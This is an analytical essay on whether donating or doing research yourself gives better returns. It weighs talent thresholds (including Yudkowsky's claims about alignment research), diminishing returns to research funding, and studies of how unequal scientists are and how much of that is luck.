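Suppose, following Lee Smolin's guess of about two dozen theorists, that twenty-four people could solve a problem. Twelve already work on it, and the other twelve are among 1,200 applicants whom no funder can tell apart. Each hire then has a one in a hundred chance of being one of the twelve. If each hire costs $110,000 a year, finding one of the twelve costs about $11 million a year on average. Progress grows in proportion to donations until the donor has hired all 1,200 applicants, for $132 million a year, and further donations add nothing. If all twenty-four already work on the problem, hiring any of the applicants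 adds nothing.

The engineer's two researchers have a 2 per cent chance of including one of the hidden twelve. If she thinks her own chance of being above the threshold is greater than that, then under the model, doing the research herself is the better choice. But someone who looks just like the other applicants has only a 1 per cent chance, and she may be no better at judging herself than funders are at judging them.

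In *Superstars & Mediocrities*, a set of lecture slides, Autor (2026) asks how much of the scarcity of talent is intrinsic and how much comes from a failure to discover talented people. A donor can help with discovery by paying for more people to try, but she can do little about intrinsic scarcity, at least within a few years.

The evidence that a threshold exists is weak. Braben's figure of 300 transformative researchers in the twentieth century, itself an assumption, counts only people who succeeded, so it doesn't show whether the others had no chance or were unlucky. If a million scientists had each had a 3 in 10,000 chance of making a transformative discovery, about 300 would have made one. Braben's belief that almost every serious researcher is capable of such work at some point fits better with the others having been unlucky.

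Smolin's two dozen differ because he counts theorists who are trying and doesn't claim that each will succeed. Both men find that few people are willing to attempt such work. A secure salary might make more people willing, but it couldn't help those who lack the ability.

### Yudkowsky's claim about alignment

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the most extreme claim of this kind. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), the list Christiano was replying to, he wrote that the field of AI safety was making no real progress and could not recognise progress if it occurred. He thought nearly everyone in it chose problems on which they could publish and appear to succeed. He therefore expected a billion dollars to buy mostly noise, which would drown out the little progress people were making elsewhere.

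He thinks the missing ability is noticing fatal difficulties without anyone else pointing them out, and he admitted that he didn't understand how it works or how to train it in others. Reading his list would not be enough, because he wanted researchers who could have written it unprompted. He also didn't expect to get good alignment work by paying acknowledged geniuses from other fields $5 million each, partly because they had proved themselves in fields where people can quickly tell which results are good. But he conceded that very talented people, especially those still in their twenties who are genuinely interested and have done the reading, have a better chance than someone picked at random. This suggests that the chance of success rises with talent and preparation more than it depends on a strict threshold.

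Yudkowsky's main evidence is that nobody else had written such a list in the roughly five years he had been too busy to write it himself. This evidence is weaker than it seems. If three other people could have written the list, and each had a one in twenty chance of doing so in any given year, the chance that none of them would write it in five years is 0.95¹⁵, or 46 per cent. Yudkowsky allowed that somebody might have had the knowledge and been unable to write it up, though he wasn't hopeful. He didn't consider that somebody might have been too busy, as he had been.

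Yudkowsky may not have worked it all out unprompted. In the LessWrong discussion of *AGI Ruin*, one commenter defended Yudkowsky's complaint that no one else was adding to the list, and remembered even *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper by other researchers that the commenter admired, as prompted work. But the same commenter doubted that Yudkowsky's claim to have started from nothing was consistent with his own essays on how his views developed. If he needed prompting too, others can't be required to do without it.

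One passage in the list suggests that he doesn't think the ability is so rare. He describes imaginary worlds with a better chance of surviving, in which half the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead and made real progress. In those worlds, he writes, ordinary geniuses routinely point out deadly problems. If people like ours could do that, then our world has enough talent, not just one person who can do the work, but most of that talent is in the wrong field or has learned the wrong habits. Paying average researchers wouldn't fix this, and by 2022 he thought it was too late for most remedies.

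### Where weak work matters

Yudkowsky's remark about noise is hard to reconcile with a pure strong-link view. If only the best result counted, a thousand bad papers would cost no more than the salaries of the people who wrote them. They can do further damage only if they mislead people, and Wentworth feared they would mislead newcomers and funders.

Such damage has clearly occurred outside alignment. Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism persuaded many parents not to vaccinate their children, and governments built policies on racial science before others discredited it. Mastroianni accepts that bad ideas can waste resources and that it may take longer than a lifetime to find out which ideas are better. His claim that the best work wins is about the long run, so it offers little reassurance to someone working on a problem with a deadline.

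One reply is that critics confuse discovering things, which is a strong-link problem, with making sure that people believe the right things, which is a weak-link problem. This answers the objection about vaccines reasonably well, but discovery also depends on the reliability of other people's work. A biologist comparing species relies on a catalogue that taxonomists have been building since Linnaeus, and invented or careless entries can spoil the comparison however clever the biologist is.

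Suppose a brilliant researcher builds an argument that holds only if twenty published findings are all true. If each finding independently has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all twenty are true is only 36 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is 82 per cent.

Mastroianni sees little point in large projects that repeat a convenient selection of studies, because most studies don't matter. That is a good reason to choose carefully which studies to check, but these twenty do matter. A donor could more than double the chance that the argument rests on sound findings by paying competent people to check these studies and replace any that fail, even if none of those people had an important idea.

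## The case that each further dollar buys less

Even if any competent researcher can contribute, twice the money may buy less than twice the progress. Researchers may repeat one another's work, or solve the easy problems first. Some work can't begin until other work is finished. There may also be too few scientists to hire, so that part of the new money only raises salaries. These causes have different consequences for a donor, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

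### Duplicated work

Economists describe research with an idea production function, a formula that relates the number of new ideas to the number of people looking for them. A common version, which goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, is

new ideas per year = θ · *L*^λ · *A*^φ.

*L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing knowledge, and θ is a constant that sets the overall rate. The exponent λ determines how the number of new ideas grows as more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas. If it is 0.75, they have 2^0.75, or 1.68, times as many, so the second hundred researchers add only 68 per cent as many ideas as the first hundred.

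The usual explanation for a λ below 1 is duplication, which economists call "stepping on toes". The earlier calculation with independent chances included only a little duplication. A λ of 0.75 implies far more, as we would expect if researchers read the same papers and rush to work on the same promising questions.

The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if old discoveries help people make new ones, as better microscopes do, and negative if people have used up the easy ideas. A low φ does not imply a low λ. If λ is 1 and φ is very negative, two researchers this year still achieve twice as much as one, although each achieves much less than earlier researchers did.

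### Easy problems go first

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what to expect from spending on problems of unknown difficulty, such as proving the Goldbach conjecture or building an economical fusion reactor. He assumed that each problem has a fixed difficulty *D*, and that a field solves it once total spending reaches *D* but gets nothing before then.

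Suppose we don't know *D* even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range, such as $10 million to $100 million, should seem more than 30 per cent likely to contain it. If we also have no reason to favour one part of the plausible range, *D* is as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $100 million and $200 million. Let *x* be the lowest plausible cost and *y* the highest. The chance that the field succeeds by the time it has spent *z* is the share of the range it has covered, measured on a logarithmic scale:

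ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

Every doubling of total spending therefore adds the same chance of success. The chance added by one more dollar is the derivative of that expression:

1 / (*z* ln(*y*/*x*)).

Only *z* changes as a field spends, and it measures the field's total spending to date rather than its annual budget. The next $1 million is therefore worth about ten times as much in a field that has spent $10 million as in one that has spent $100 million. If solving a problem could plausibly cost anywhere from $1 million to $10 billion, then, as estimated before any money is spent, the eleventh million has a 1.0 per cent chance of solving it and the hundred-and-first has a 0.11 per cent chance.

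The gap narrows once we account for past failure. If a field has spent $100 million without success, *D* must be higher than that, which leaves a narrower range of possible values. The two chances become 1.4 per cent and 0.22 per cent, a ratio of about six. These figures depend on being confident that the problem would cost no more than $10 billion to solve. In a version with no upper limit, which Cotton-Barratt also considers, the ratio stays at ten.

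The formula fits a problem poorly if someone already knows a slow but certain way to solve it. If an exhaustive search would cost $1 billion, the chance of success jumps as total spending nears $1 billion, and money that brings the field close to that sum may be worth more than money spent earlier.

Cotton-Barratt extended the argument from a single problem to a field with many. A field might have ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. Solving the first group would cost $10 million, the second $100 million and the third $1 billion. If harder problems are no more valuable on average, each tenfold increase in spending buys the same benefit.

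Returns can diminish even if researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, because if they work equally on all of them, they still finish the easy ones first. Cotton-Barratt modelled this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. Under exactly logarithmic returns, an extra unit of effort would be worth a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. In the spreadsheet it was worth about a quarter as much, because every solved problem freed effort for the others. He suspected that real fields behave differently, since new work usually raises new questions.

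He excluded fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the next, because progress there comes in a jump. Someone who thinks alignment depends on a single insight should use the formula for a single problem, under which the expected return on each further dollar still falls.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed the same law in 1978, though Cotton-Barratt learned this only after working out his own model. Rescher observed that the number of first-rate discoveries grew steadily while the resources for science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. This evidence is only suggestive, because "first-rate" is partly a comparison with other work of the period. If historians pick out about the same number of great discoveries in every decade, the total will grow steadily whatever the true returns are.

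This objection applies less to new drug approvals in the United States, which have also grown roughly linearly while resources have grown exponentially. Stricter regulation could be part of the reason approvals haven't grown faster, and Cotton-Barratt doesn't claim that a shortage of easy drugs is the whole explanation.

He expects returns to fall more slowly in young fields. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. A donor to a new field might therefore expect the next dollar to be worth about a third as much after the field grows tenfold, rather than the tenth that the logarithmic rule gives.

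### Work that has to happen in order

A donor may care less about the number of discoveries than about the date of the last one she needs. Suppose a problem requires *S* years of work that people must do in sequence, because each step depends on the result of the one before, and *W* researcher-years of work that they can share out. With *n* researchers, the time to a solution is

*S* + *W*/*n*.

The table takes *S* as 10 years and *W* as 100 researcher-years, and assumes that everyone draws a salary of $110,000 until the end.

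| Researchers | Years to a solution | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | $22 million |
| 20 | 15 | $33 million |
| 100 | 11 | $121 million |

Going from ten researchers to twenty costs $2.2 million for each year saved, while going from twenty to a hundred costs $22 million. No number of researchers can finish in less than ten years, so a donor who needs an answer sooner can't get it by spending more.

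Money can sometimes shorten a sequence of experiments. If the result of a three-year experiment will decide which of two experiments comes next, a well-funded field can start both without waiting for the result and later discard one. The cost rises quickly, because three such choices in a row lead to eight possible experiments, and the field needs only one of them.

Extra people may even slow the work down. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers take up the time of the people who understand the project, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. The rapid growth in the number of pairs was encouraging when the pairs were ideas to combine, but it adds work when they are people who need to talk to each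 other.

Suppose that training and meetings add two weeks to the project in the table for each person hired. Fifty people would then finish in about fourteen years, and a hundred would take about fifteen. Hiring more than fifty people therefore costs the donor more and makes the project take longer.

However, Brooks was writing about a single product whose parts had to fit together. Research groups that only read one another's papers have much less to coordinate. A donor who worries about Brooks's law can start a new group instead of enlarging an existing one, although two groups that seldom talk are more likely to duplicate each other's work.

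### A shortage of scientists

A field can spend more without doing more research. Most research and development spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay, so part of any increase in government spending goes to raising existing scientists' pay. Goolsbee (1998) tested this with American survey data on wages in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in occupations tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

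*Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the research, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same pay increases. This makes it less likely that a general rise in engineers' pay explains the result.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of research policy's effects may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If so, a programme that seemed to buy 100 units of extra research bought between 67 and 77. He also argued that public money displaces private research by raising wages, since even a computer manufacturer with no federal funding has to pay its electrical engineers more.

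*Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, cites a World Bank review that found the opposite, that public funding draws in private spending. This only partly answers Goolsbee, because a study that counts dollars can't rule out the problem he described. Higher salaries raise a company's research spending even if nobody does more research.

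Given time, better pay and secure posts can attract more people into science, so the speed of a funding increase matters as well as its size. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, doubled between 1998 and 2003 and then stayed roughly flat before adjusting for inflation. The agency's supporters in Congress had asked for a doubling over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found that the surge and subsequent slowdown caused substantial problems in the job market for researchers, and that the money did not fix the poor career prospects that deter young people from science.

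Researchers' responses were part of the trouble. When an agency offers more and larger grants, they submit more proposals. When it then cuts the number of awards, they each submit several to improve their chances, so reviewers have to read more proposals to award fewer grants. Freeman and Van Reenen recommended steady growth towards a chosen share of national income, with temporary funding to cushion sudden changes. They would also favour a younger researcher over an equally good older one, because researchers learn from holding a grant and the younger one has longer to use what they learn.

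### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology or economy divided by the effective number of researchers behind it. The density of computer chips has kept doubling at the pace of Moore's law, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so by this measure each researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much.

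Bloom and colleagues also found research productivity falling in other technologies, including crop yields, and in the American economy as a whole. According to *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, the number of researchers has grown to 23 times its 1930 level, while economic growth has stayed the same or slowed. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity within firms fell by about 10 per cent a year in one dataset and 8 per cent in another, so it halves every seven or eight years. Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund that applied the method outside the United States, with similar results.

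These figures compare researchers in different decades, but a donor needs to know whether hiring two more researchers now would produce twice as much as hiring one. Bloom and colleagues assume in their main estimate for the American economy that λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas in any given year. Their evidence suggests that a donor today gets less for each salary than a donor in 1971 did, but it doesn't show that the second salary she funds buys less than the first.

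Whether the decline is real depends partly on how one measures progress. In *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the paper, Equitable Growth asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If plant breeders add two bushels per acre every year, yields grow by 2 per cent when they start at 100 bushels and by 1 per cent when they start at 200. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, the breeders' productivity has halved, although they still add two bushels a year. For computer chips, measuring absolute gains turns the decline into an increase. Each doubling of density adds as many transistors to a given area as all the earlier doublings combined, so a researcher today adds vastly more transistors than one in 1971.

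Economists start from percentages because growth has been roughly exponential for a very long time. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* says it would be an incredible coincidence if every policy and outside event happened to cancel out to a constant rate. This reasoning applies to whole economies, but nobody expects progress on a single mathematical problem to compound at 2 per cent a year.

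Output per researcher can also fall for reasons other than ideas getting harder to find. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns ever more fuel without accelerating. The engine may have reached its limit, or someone may have left the brake on. If scientists spend more of their time on grant applications than they used to, as Mastroianni complains, research productivity will fall even if good ideas are as easy to find as before. A donor could then do better than the average suggests by funding researchers without requiring the paperwork.

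The count of researchers is doubtful as well. Bloom and colleagues estimated it for the whole economy by dividing investment in intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out that this may miss a fall in quality, since the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. Matching a technology to its researchers is also hard. Bloom and colleagues left out the falling price of light because they couldn't measure all the research behind it, which included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

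Erdil and colleagues then estimated both exponents from the same American data. The table gives their result alongside Bloom and colleagues' estimate and a recent one for software, all converted to the symbols used above. The fourth column, λ/(1 − φ), is the long-run return to research. If it is 0.25, the number of researchers must grow by 4 per cent a year to keep productivity growing by 1 per cent a year. The last column shows how much higher *A* eventually is if a society permanently doubles its number of researchers.

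| What *A* measures | λ | φ | λ/(1 − φ) | Eventual gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity, with λ assumed to be 1 | 1 | −2.1 | 0.32 | 25% |
| US productivity, with λ estimated | 1.33 | −4.4 | 0.25 | 19% |
| Software efficiency | 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.25 | 138% |

The second row is weak evidence that λ is above 1, because its standard error is about 0.8 and almost any plausible value is consistent with the data. Productivity and the number of researchers rose together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of figures are only about as useful as three for telling the two exponents apart. Erdil and colleagues could not even reject a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers makes no difference. They took this as support for critics who had said that Bloom and colleagues measured research effort badly.

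The software figures come from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. *GATE* takes its long-run return of 1.25 from work by Erdil and co-authors on areas such as computer vision and computer chess. It combines this with a λ of 0.4, although another calculation in the model uses 0.14. If 0.4 is right, doubling the number of researchers speeds up software progress by only 32 per cent at first. The eventual gain is much larger because software improvements seem to get harder to find only slowly.

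Other research also suggests heavy duplication. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews by Neves and Sequeira that combined many earlier estimates. One found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, and the other found only weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows. Older studies, mostly based on patents, agree with the first. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects estimates between 0.10 and 0.56 for what appears to be the same exponent as λ. However, patents measure output, and a company that doubles its research may get better patents instead of twice as many.

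In this formula, the next researcher adds λ times as much as the average researcher. If λ is 0.4, a donor who judges a field by its average results will overestimate her own effect by a factor of 2.5. For most fields, nobody has a good estimate of λ, and the data needed to estimate it can't be collected for an unsolved problem with no agreed measure of progress.

### Why small gifts still buy in proportion

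Returns are still nearly proportional for a single small donor, as noted earlier, because a short stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight. Suppose returns are logarithmic and a field has spent $70 million so far. The engineer's first salary of $110,000 adds ln(70.11/70) and her second adds ln(70.22/70.11), which is 0.16 per cent less, so the two together buy 1.998 times as much as the first.

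How much each salary buys still depends on the field. If the field had already spent $700 million, each salary would buy about a tenth as much progress, but two would still buy twice as much as one. Diminishing returns therefore give a small donor good reason to look for a neglected field, but little reason to give less to the field she has chosen or to divide her gift among several.

In a very small field, adding even one person can noticeably reduce what the next one contributes. In the example of serial work, the eleventh researcher brings the solution forward by eleven months and the twelfth by nine. Progress also isn't proportional to money when a purchase can't be divided, since half the price of a machine buys nothing unless someone else pays the other half. And donors who reason alike can together give enough to substantially lower the return on each dollar. If a thousand engineers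 each gave $220,000 to the field that had spent $70 million, they would buy less than half the progress predicted by adding up their separate calculations.

Most of these effects would hold back the engineer's own research as much as that of the two people she could fund, so they hardly affect her choice between donating and direct work. A shortage of scientists does affect it, because she would slightly worsen the shortage by donating and slightly ease it by becoming a researcher. At the lower of the two figures implied by Goolsbee's estimate, only 67 per cent of extra money becomes extra research, so her two salaries would buy the work of about 1.3 researchers. For direct work to match donating, she would then need to be only about 1.3 times as good as the people she could fund, instead of twice as good.

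That figure describes federal spending across the whole American economy, so it may not fit a donor who cares about one problem. Her two researchers must leave other jobs. Hiring them adds two people to the problem if they were working on advertising software, but it may add nobody if they come from another group that works on the same problem and can't replace them.

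## How unequal researchers are, and how much of it is luck

A small minority of scientists write a large share of the papers and receive an even larger share of the citations. Nobody disputes this, but people disagree about why. If leading scientists succeeded because of ability, a donor should try to find more people like them, but if they were mostly lucky, the next competent researcher she hires may have about as good a chance as they had.

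### How much a few people publish

The statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with *n* papers is roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every hundred authors with one paper, there is about one with ten. According to Nintil, the exponent may differ between disciplines, but a handful of people publish a very large share of the papers in each.

If 10,000 people in a field have written exactly one paper each, Lotka's law predicts that another 2,500 have written two, 100 have written ten and one has written a hundred. If nobody has written more than a hundred, and ignoring joint papers, people with ten or more make up 6 per cent of all authors and have written 45 per cent of the papers. Shockley's model, in which small advantages multiply, is one explanation for this pattern.

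Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, looked for people who had published every year from 1996 to 2011. Of about 15 million authors in Scopus, a database of scientific papers, 150,608 had done so, just under 1 per cent. Their names are on 42 per cent of all the papers from those years, and on 2,778 (87 per cent) of the 3,190 papers that received more than 1,000 citations.

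A paper counts towards the 87 per cent if any one of its authors belongs to the core 1 per cent of scientists. Core members average 123 papers each, compared with five for everyone else, so they account for about a fifth of all the names on papers. A paper with ten names drawn at random from that pool would have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one core member. If the most cited papers tend to have many authors, the 87 per cent figure is weak evidence that the core had the ideas or did nearly all the important work.

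The 15 million are also an odd comparison group, because more than half published in only one year, and Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that many were trainees or support staff. The core also excludes anyone who started in 1998 or retired in 2010, however good they were.

Counting by h-index makes the elite in the same data look much larger. About 110,000 members of the core had an h-index of at least 16, meaning at least 16 papers with at least 16 citations each, but so did about 144,000 people outside it. Core members were far more likely to reach this level, though most of the scientists who reached it were not in the core.

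### Whom physicists cite

Counting papers can't settle the dispute between the Ortega and Newton hypotheses, because the elite might still build on the many papers by ordinary scientists. In their 1972 paper, Jonathan and Stephen Cole took the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists and checked whose work it cited. The first two columns of figures below come from Nintil's account. The last column compares citations per member of each group with citations per person outside it.

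| Group | Share of the field | Share of citations | Citations per head, compared with everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists in the top nine departments | 21% | 60% | 5.6 times |
| Winners of at least one award | 26% | 70% | 6.6 times |
| Highly cited authors | 8% | 43% | 8.7 times |

The bottom row is partly circular. The Coles defined highly cited authors by how many citations they received, so those authors were bound to have a large share. The top row is better evidence because membership of a top department doesn't depend as directly on citations.

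The Coles then looked at papers in *Physical Review*, a leading physics journal, and found that even papers of little impact relied mainly on the work of a small elite. They also reported that 80 per cent of the journal's articles from 1963 had four citations or fewer in the 1966 Science Citation Index, and that 47 per cent had one or none. They concluded that most published work made little impact on physics. But the index was compiled annually, as The Spectator explained at the time, so these figures cover only a single year's citations. An article cited twice a year for a decade would be among the 80 per cent, even though it had twenty citations in total.

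Others soon repeated the test. Zuckerman (2018), who was a colleague of the Coles at Columbia University, writes in *The Sociology of Science and the Garfield Effect* that the later tests "largely but not entirely" agreed with their findings.

### Influences that nobody cites

Michael MacRoberts and B. R. MacRoberts objected in the 1980s that references leave out much of what influenced a paper. They described how this could create an apparent elite. Suppose a paper builds on ten earlier ones and cites them all. Later authors who use its results take the earlier ten for granted and cite only the new paper. It collects hundreds of citations, while the ten papers that made it possible are overlooked. Einstein's early papers had no formal references, although he drew on Mach and Planck.

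Incomplete references would matter less if authors forgot people at random, because the omissions would cancel out over thousands of papers. MacRoberts (1997), in the letter *Validation of Citation Analysis*, wrote that his only real disagreement with Eugene Garfield, the creator of the Science Citation Index, was over whether the bias was random, as Garfield thought, or systematic, as MacRoberts did. By MacRoberts's account of their private letters, Garfield also rejected the Coles' conclusion and believed that science is the work of everyone in it.

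If half the influences on a field come from its elite, and authors cite all of those but only a quarter of the others, the elite will receive 80 per cent of the citations. Citation counts will then overstate the elite's influence, however many papers a study includes.

However, the bias would have to be very large to explain everything the Coles found. If authors were twice as likely to cite an influence from a top department as an equally important one from elsewhere, the true share of those departments would be 43 per cent instead of 60. That is still about twice their share of physicists. Authors would have to favour the top departments by a factor of 5.6 to remove the difference.

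Cole and Cole (1987), *Testing the Ortega hypothesis*, answered the MacRoberts in a special issue of the journal *Scientometrics*. MacRoberts says nobody told him about the issue until Garfield mentioned it in 1996. Nintil's own reply is that complete references might make science look even more unequal. Biologists routinely mention PCR, a method of copying DNA, without citing its inventors. If they cited the inventors every time, a paper that already has a huge number of citations would have many more. Nintil concedes that this is a guess that needs testing. I expect famous methods do lose citations because everyone knows them, but so do obscure results that hardly anyone has heard of.

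### Ten million references

The largest test, by Bornmann and colleagues, used about 868,000 papers published in 2003 and the 9.8 million references in them to papers from 1996 onwards. They sorted both the citing and the cited papers into classes by number of citations, from the top 1 per cent down to the bottom half. If the Ortega hypothesis is right, top papers and ordinary papers should rely equally on work of medium impact. If the Newton hypothesis is right, top papers should cite earlier top papers more than ordinary papers do. Everyone cites highly cited papers often, so the test considers only the difference between the two groups, which avoids the circularity in the Coles' figures.

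In all four fields studied, top papers cited other top papers more, and medium-impact papers cited more medium-impact work. The difference was large in the life and health sciences, smaller in the physical sciences and smallest in the social sciences. Nintil reads the results as showing that, in the life sciences, more than half the references in the top 1 per cent of papers went to earlier papers in the top 1 per cent.

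The social science result is much weaker evidence than the others. Only 3 per cent of the references in the social science papers were to journals in the database, compared with 43 per cent in the life sciences, because social scientists often publish in books. Bornmann and colleagues also suggest that the social sciences are split into schools of thought that have little to do with one another, so there may be no single body of top work to cite.

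Bornmann and colleagues checked whether lazy authors citing whatever everyone else cites could explain the results. The results hardly changed when they repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002. Authors who published in 2003 had mostly written their papers too early to know which of the 2002 papers would become popular.

This rules out copying from citation counts, but not deference to reputation. An author in 2002 could not see how many citations a new paper would get, but could see that a famous professor had written it. Crowded topics are another possible explanation. When thousands of people work on one topic, they cite one another, so many of their papers collect a lot of citations, while equally good papers on a quiet topic collect few. Comparing papers across a field as broad as medicine would then show top papers citing top papers even if no group of researchers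 were better than the rest.

### Could science manage with fewer scientists?

The Coles tentatively concluded from their data that if most physicists produced work that hardly anyone used, physics might advance just as fast with far fewer of them. They wanted the remaining scientists to have more resources each. Nintil says that in physics their proposal would have meant halving the number of new doctorates.

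Citations show whose work scientists used, but not whether the elite could have succeeded without everyone else. As Bornmann and colleagues admit, a notable share of the papers that top papers cite are of medium impact, and nobody knows whether the top papers would have been possible without them. References also leave out technicians and other kinds of help, which matter most in the experimental sciences Ortega was writing about. Bornmann and colleagues still thought that the life and health sciences would probably lose little by supporting only excellent work, and they asked for further studies to test this.

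The Coles accepted that 15 to 20 per cent of the work cited in important papers came from scientists outside the elite, but argued that many other people could have done that work. Murray Gell-Mann, the physicist who proposed quarks, would be much harder to replace than someone he cited once.

That argument works only while there are people to spare. If a discovery depends on ten careful measurements and a hundred people could make them, the field can lose fifty of those people without harm, but it can't lose all of them. An ordinary researcher is worth far more to a field that has too few than to one that has plenty, and a donor can't tell from citations which kind of field she is looking at.

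The Coles also thought ordinary scientists were not useful as teachers, because members of the elite mostly train one another. Nine universities had awarded doctorates to 69 per cent of the members of the National Academy of Sciences and 80 per cent of American Nobel laureates. The Coles worried more about recruitment. They believed that university departments could pick out the best applicants, but that if science became smaller, some very bright people might choose another career and never apply.

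The physicist and historian Derek Price had argued that the number of good scientists grows more slowly than the total number of scientists. American physics provided a rough test of this, because universities hired many more young physicists in the early 1960s and then sharply cut back. Cole and Meyer (1985), in *Little science, big science revisited*, counted the new assistant professors in doctorate-granting physics departments each year from 1963 to 1975 and checked how many were cited at least once within three years. If Price was right, the share who were cited should have fallen when universities hired more people and risen when they hired fewer.

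It stayed roughly constant. Stephen Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute is "a linear function" of the number who enter science. They said their data did not support the 1972 suggestion, which Cole had co-written, that science could shrink without slowing down.

For a donor, this is more useful than the studies of references, because it comes close to measuring what the additional people contributed. It suggests that universities had not run out of capable candidates even when they were hiring fastest. But one citation is a very low bar, and 45 per cent of the assistant professors appointed between 1963 and 1965 had none in eleven years, according to Nintil. Only 25 per cent had five or more in any of the study's four periods. The result could hold for competent physicists without holding for great ones.

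We should also expect a constant share because twice as many physicists write roughly twice as many references. Twice as many people can then be cited at least once, whether or not physicists learn anything more.

When jobs became scarce, departments could be choosier, yet the people they chose were no more likely to be cited. Nintil also suggests that departments may have been unable to tell good candidates from the best ones. Another possible explanation is that the scarcity drove able people away, as the Coles had feared. Cole and Meyer linked a decline in the number of talented young physicists to the tighter job market.

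### Ability and chance in a career

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed the equal-odds rule, under which the number of important works a person produces is, on average, proportional to their total output. If one paper in a hundred is important, a scientist who writes 200 papers can expect two important ones, as can a group of ten scientists who write 20 papers each. Under this rule, prolific people have more successes because they make more attempts, so a donor should do just as well by paying for the same number of attempts by less prolific people.

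The rule doesn't quite fit the data of Ioannidis and colleagues. Thirty-eight per cent of the people who published every year averaged at least 20 citations per paper, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Among people with the same total number of papers, those who published every year also had more citations, but only if the total was above 50. Below that, they did no better than people who had missed a single year. So some scientists' papers seem to have better odds than others', although part of the difference could come from their fields.

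Sinatra and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, tried to separate the scientist's own contribution from luck. They found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. Scientists often have their greatest success fairly early, but only because that is when they publish most. Nothing in the order of the papers suggests that scientists get better with experience or run out of ideas.

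They explained this with a model in which a paper's impact is *Q* × *p*. Here *p* is luck, which varies from paper to paper and has the same distribution for everyone. *Q* is specific to each scientist and stays about the same throughout a career. With the same luck, a scientist with a higher *Q* tends to produce a more cited paper.

Luck can hide a real difference between researchers. Suppose one researcher has twice the *Q* of another, and luck follows a log-normal distribution in which about two papers in three have an impact within a factor of 2.7 of what is typical for their author. If we compare one paper by each, the weaker researcher's will have more impact 31 per cent of the time, but if we compare the typical impact of ten papers by each, the weaker researcher will come out ahead only 6 per cent of the time. A funder who judges people by a single result will therefore often choose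 wrongly, and on a long-horizon problem there may be only one result to judge.

In this model, researchers differ in a lasting way, so it matters whom a donor hires. But expected impact is proportional to *Q*, so the contributions of average researchers still add up, as they do in Shockley's model. The *Q* model therefore supports neither extreme in the debate. *Q* also reflects circumstances as well as ability, because Sinatra and colleagues estimated it from citations. A scientist who spends a whole career in a fashionable field or a rich laboratory will have a high *Q* partly for that reason.

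Better evidence about ability would come from a measurement made before a career begins. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) used scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school pupils scored out of 42. Each additional point was associated with about 2.6 per cent more mathematics publications later and 4.5 per cent more citations. If the percentages compound, ten extra points would go with about 55 per cent more citations. They also found that gold medallists were about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the ten best mathematics departments.

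Teenagers have no scientific reputation, so it is hard to attribute all of this to luck or prestige, though a medal may help someone get into a good university. The contestants were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, and their scores still distinguished between them, which counts against the view that talent stops mattering above some level. But a 55 per cent advantage is far too small to make the lower scorer useless. Mathematics probably also rewards this sort of talent more than most sciences do, since contest problems resemble research problems more closely in mathematics than in, say, ecology.

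### The Matthew effect

Scientists who already have prestige also tend to receive more credit, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. Stephen Turner and Daryl Chubin, who proposed the Ecclesiastes hypothesis, thought that differences in talent were real but small, and that luck decided which of many similar scientists became eminent. Nintil finds small differences implausible, given the research on intelligence and creativity.

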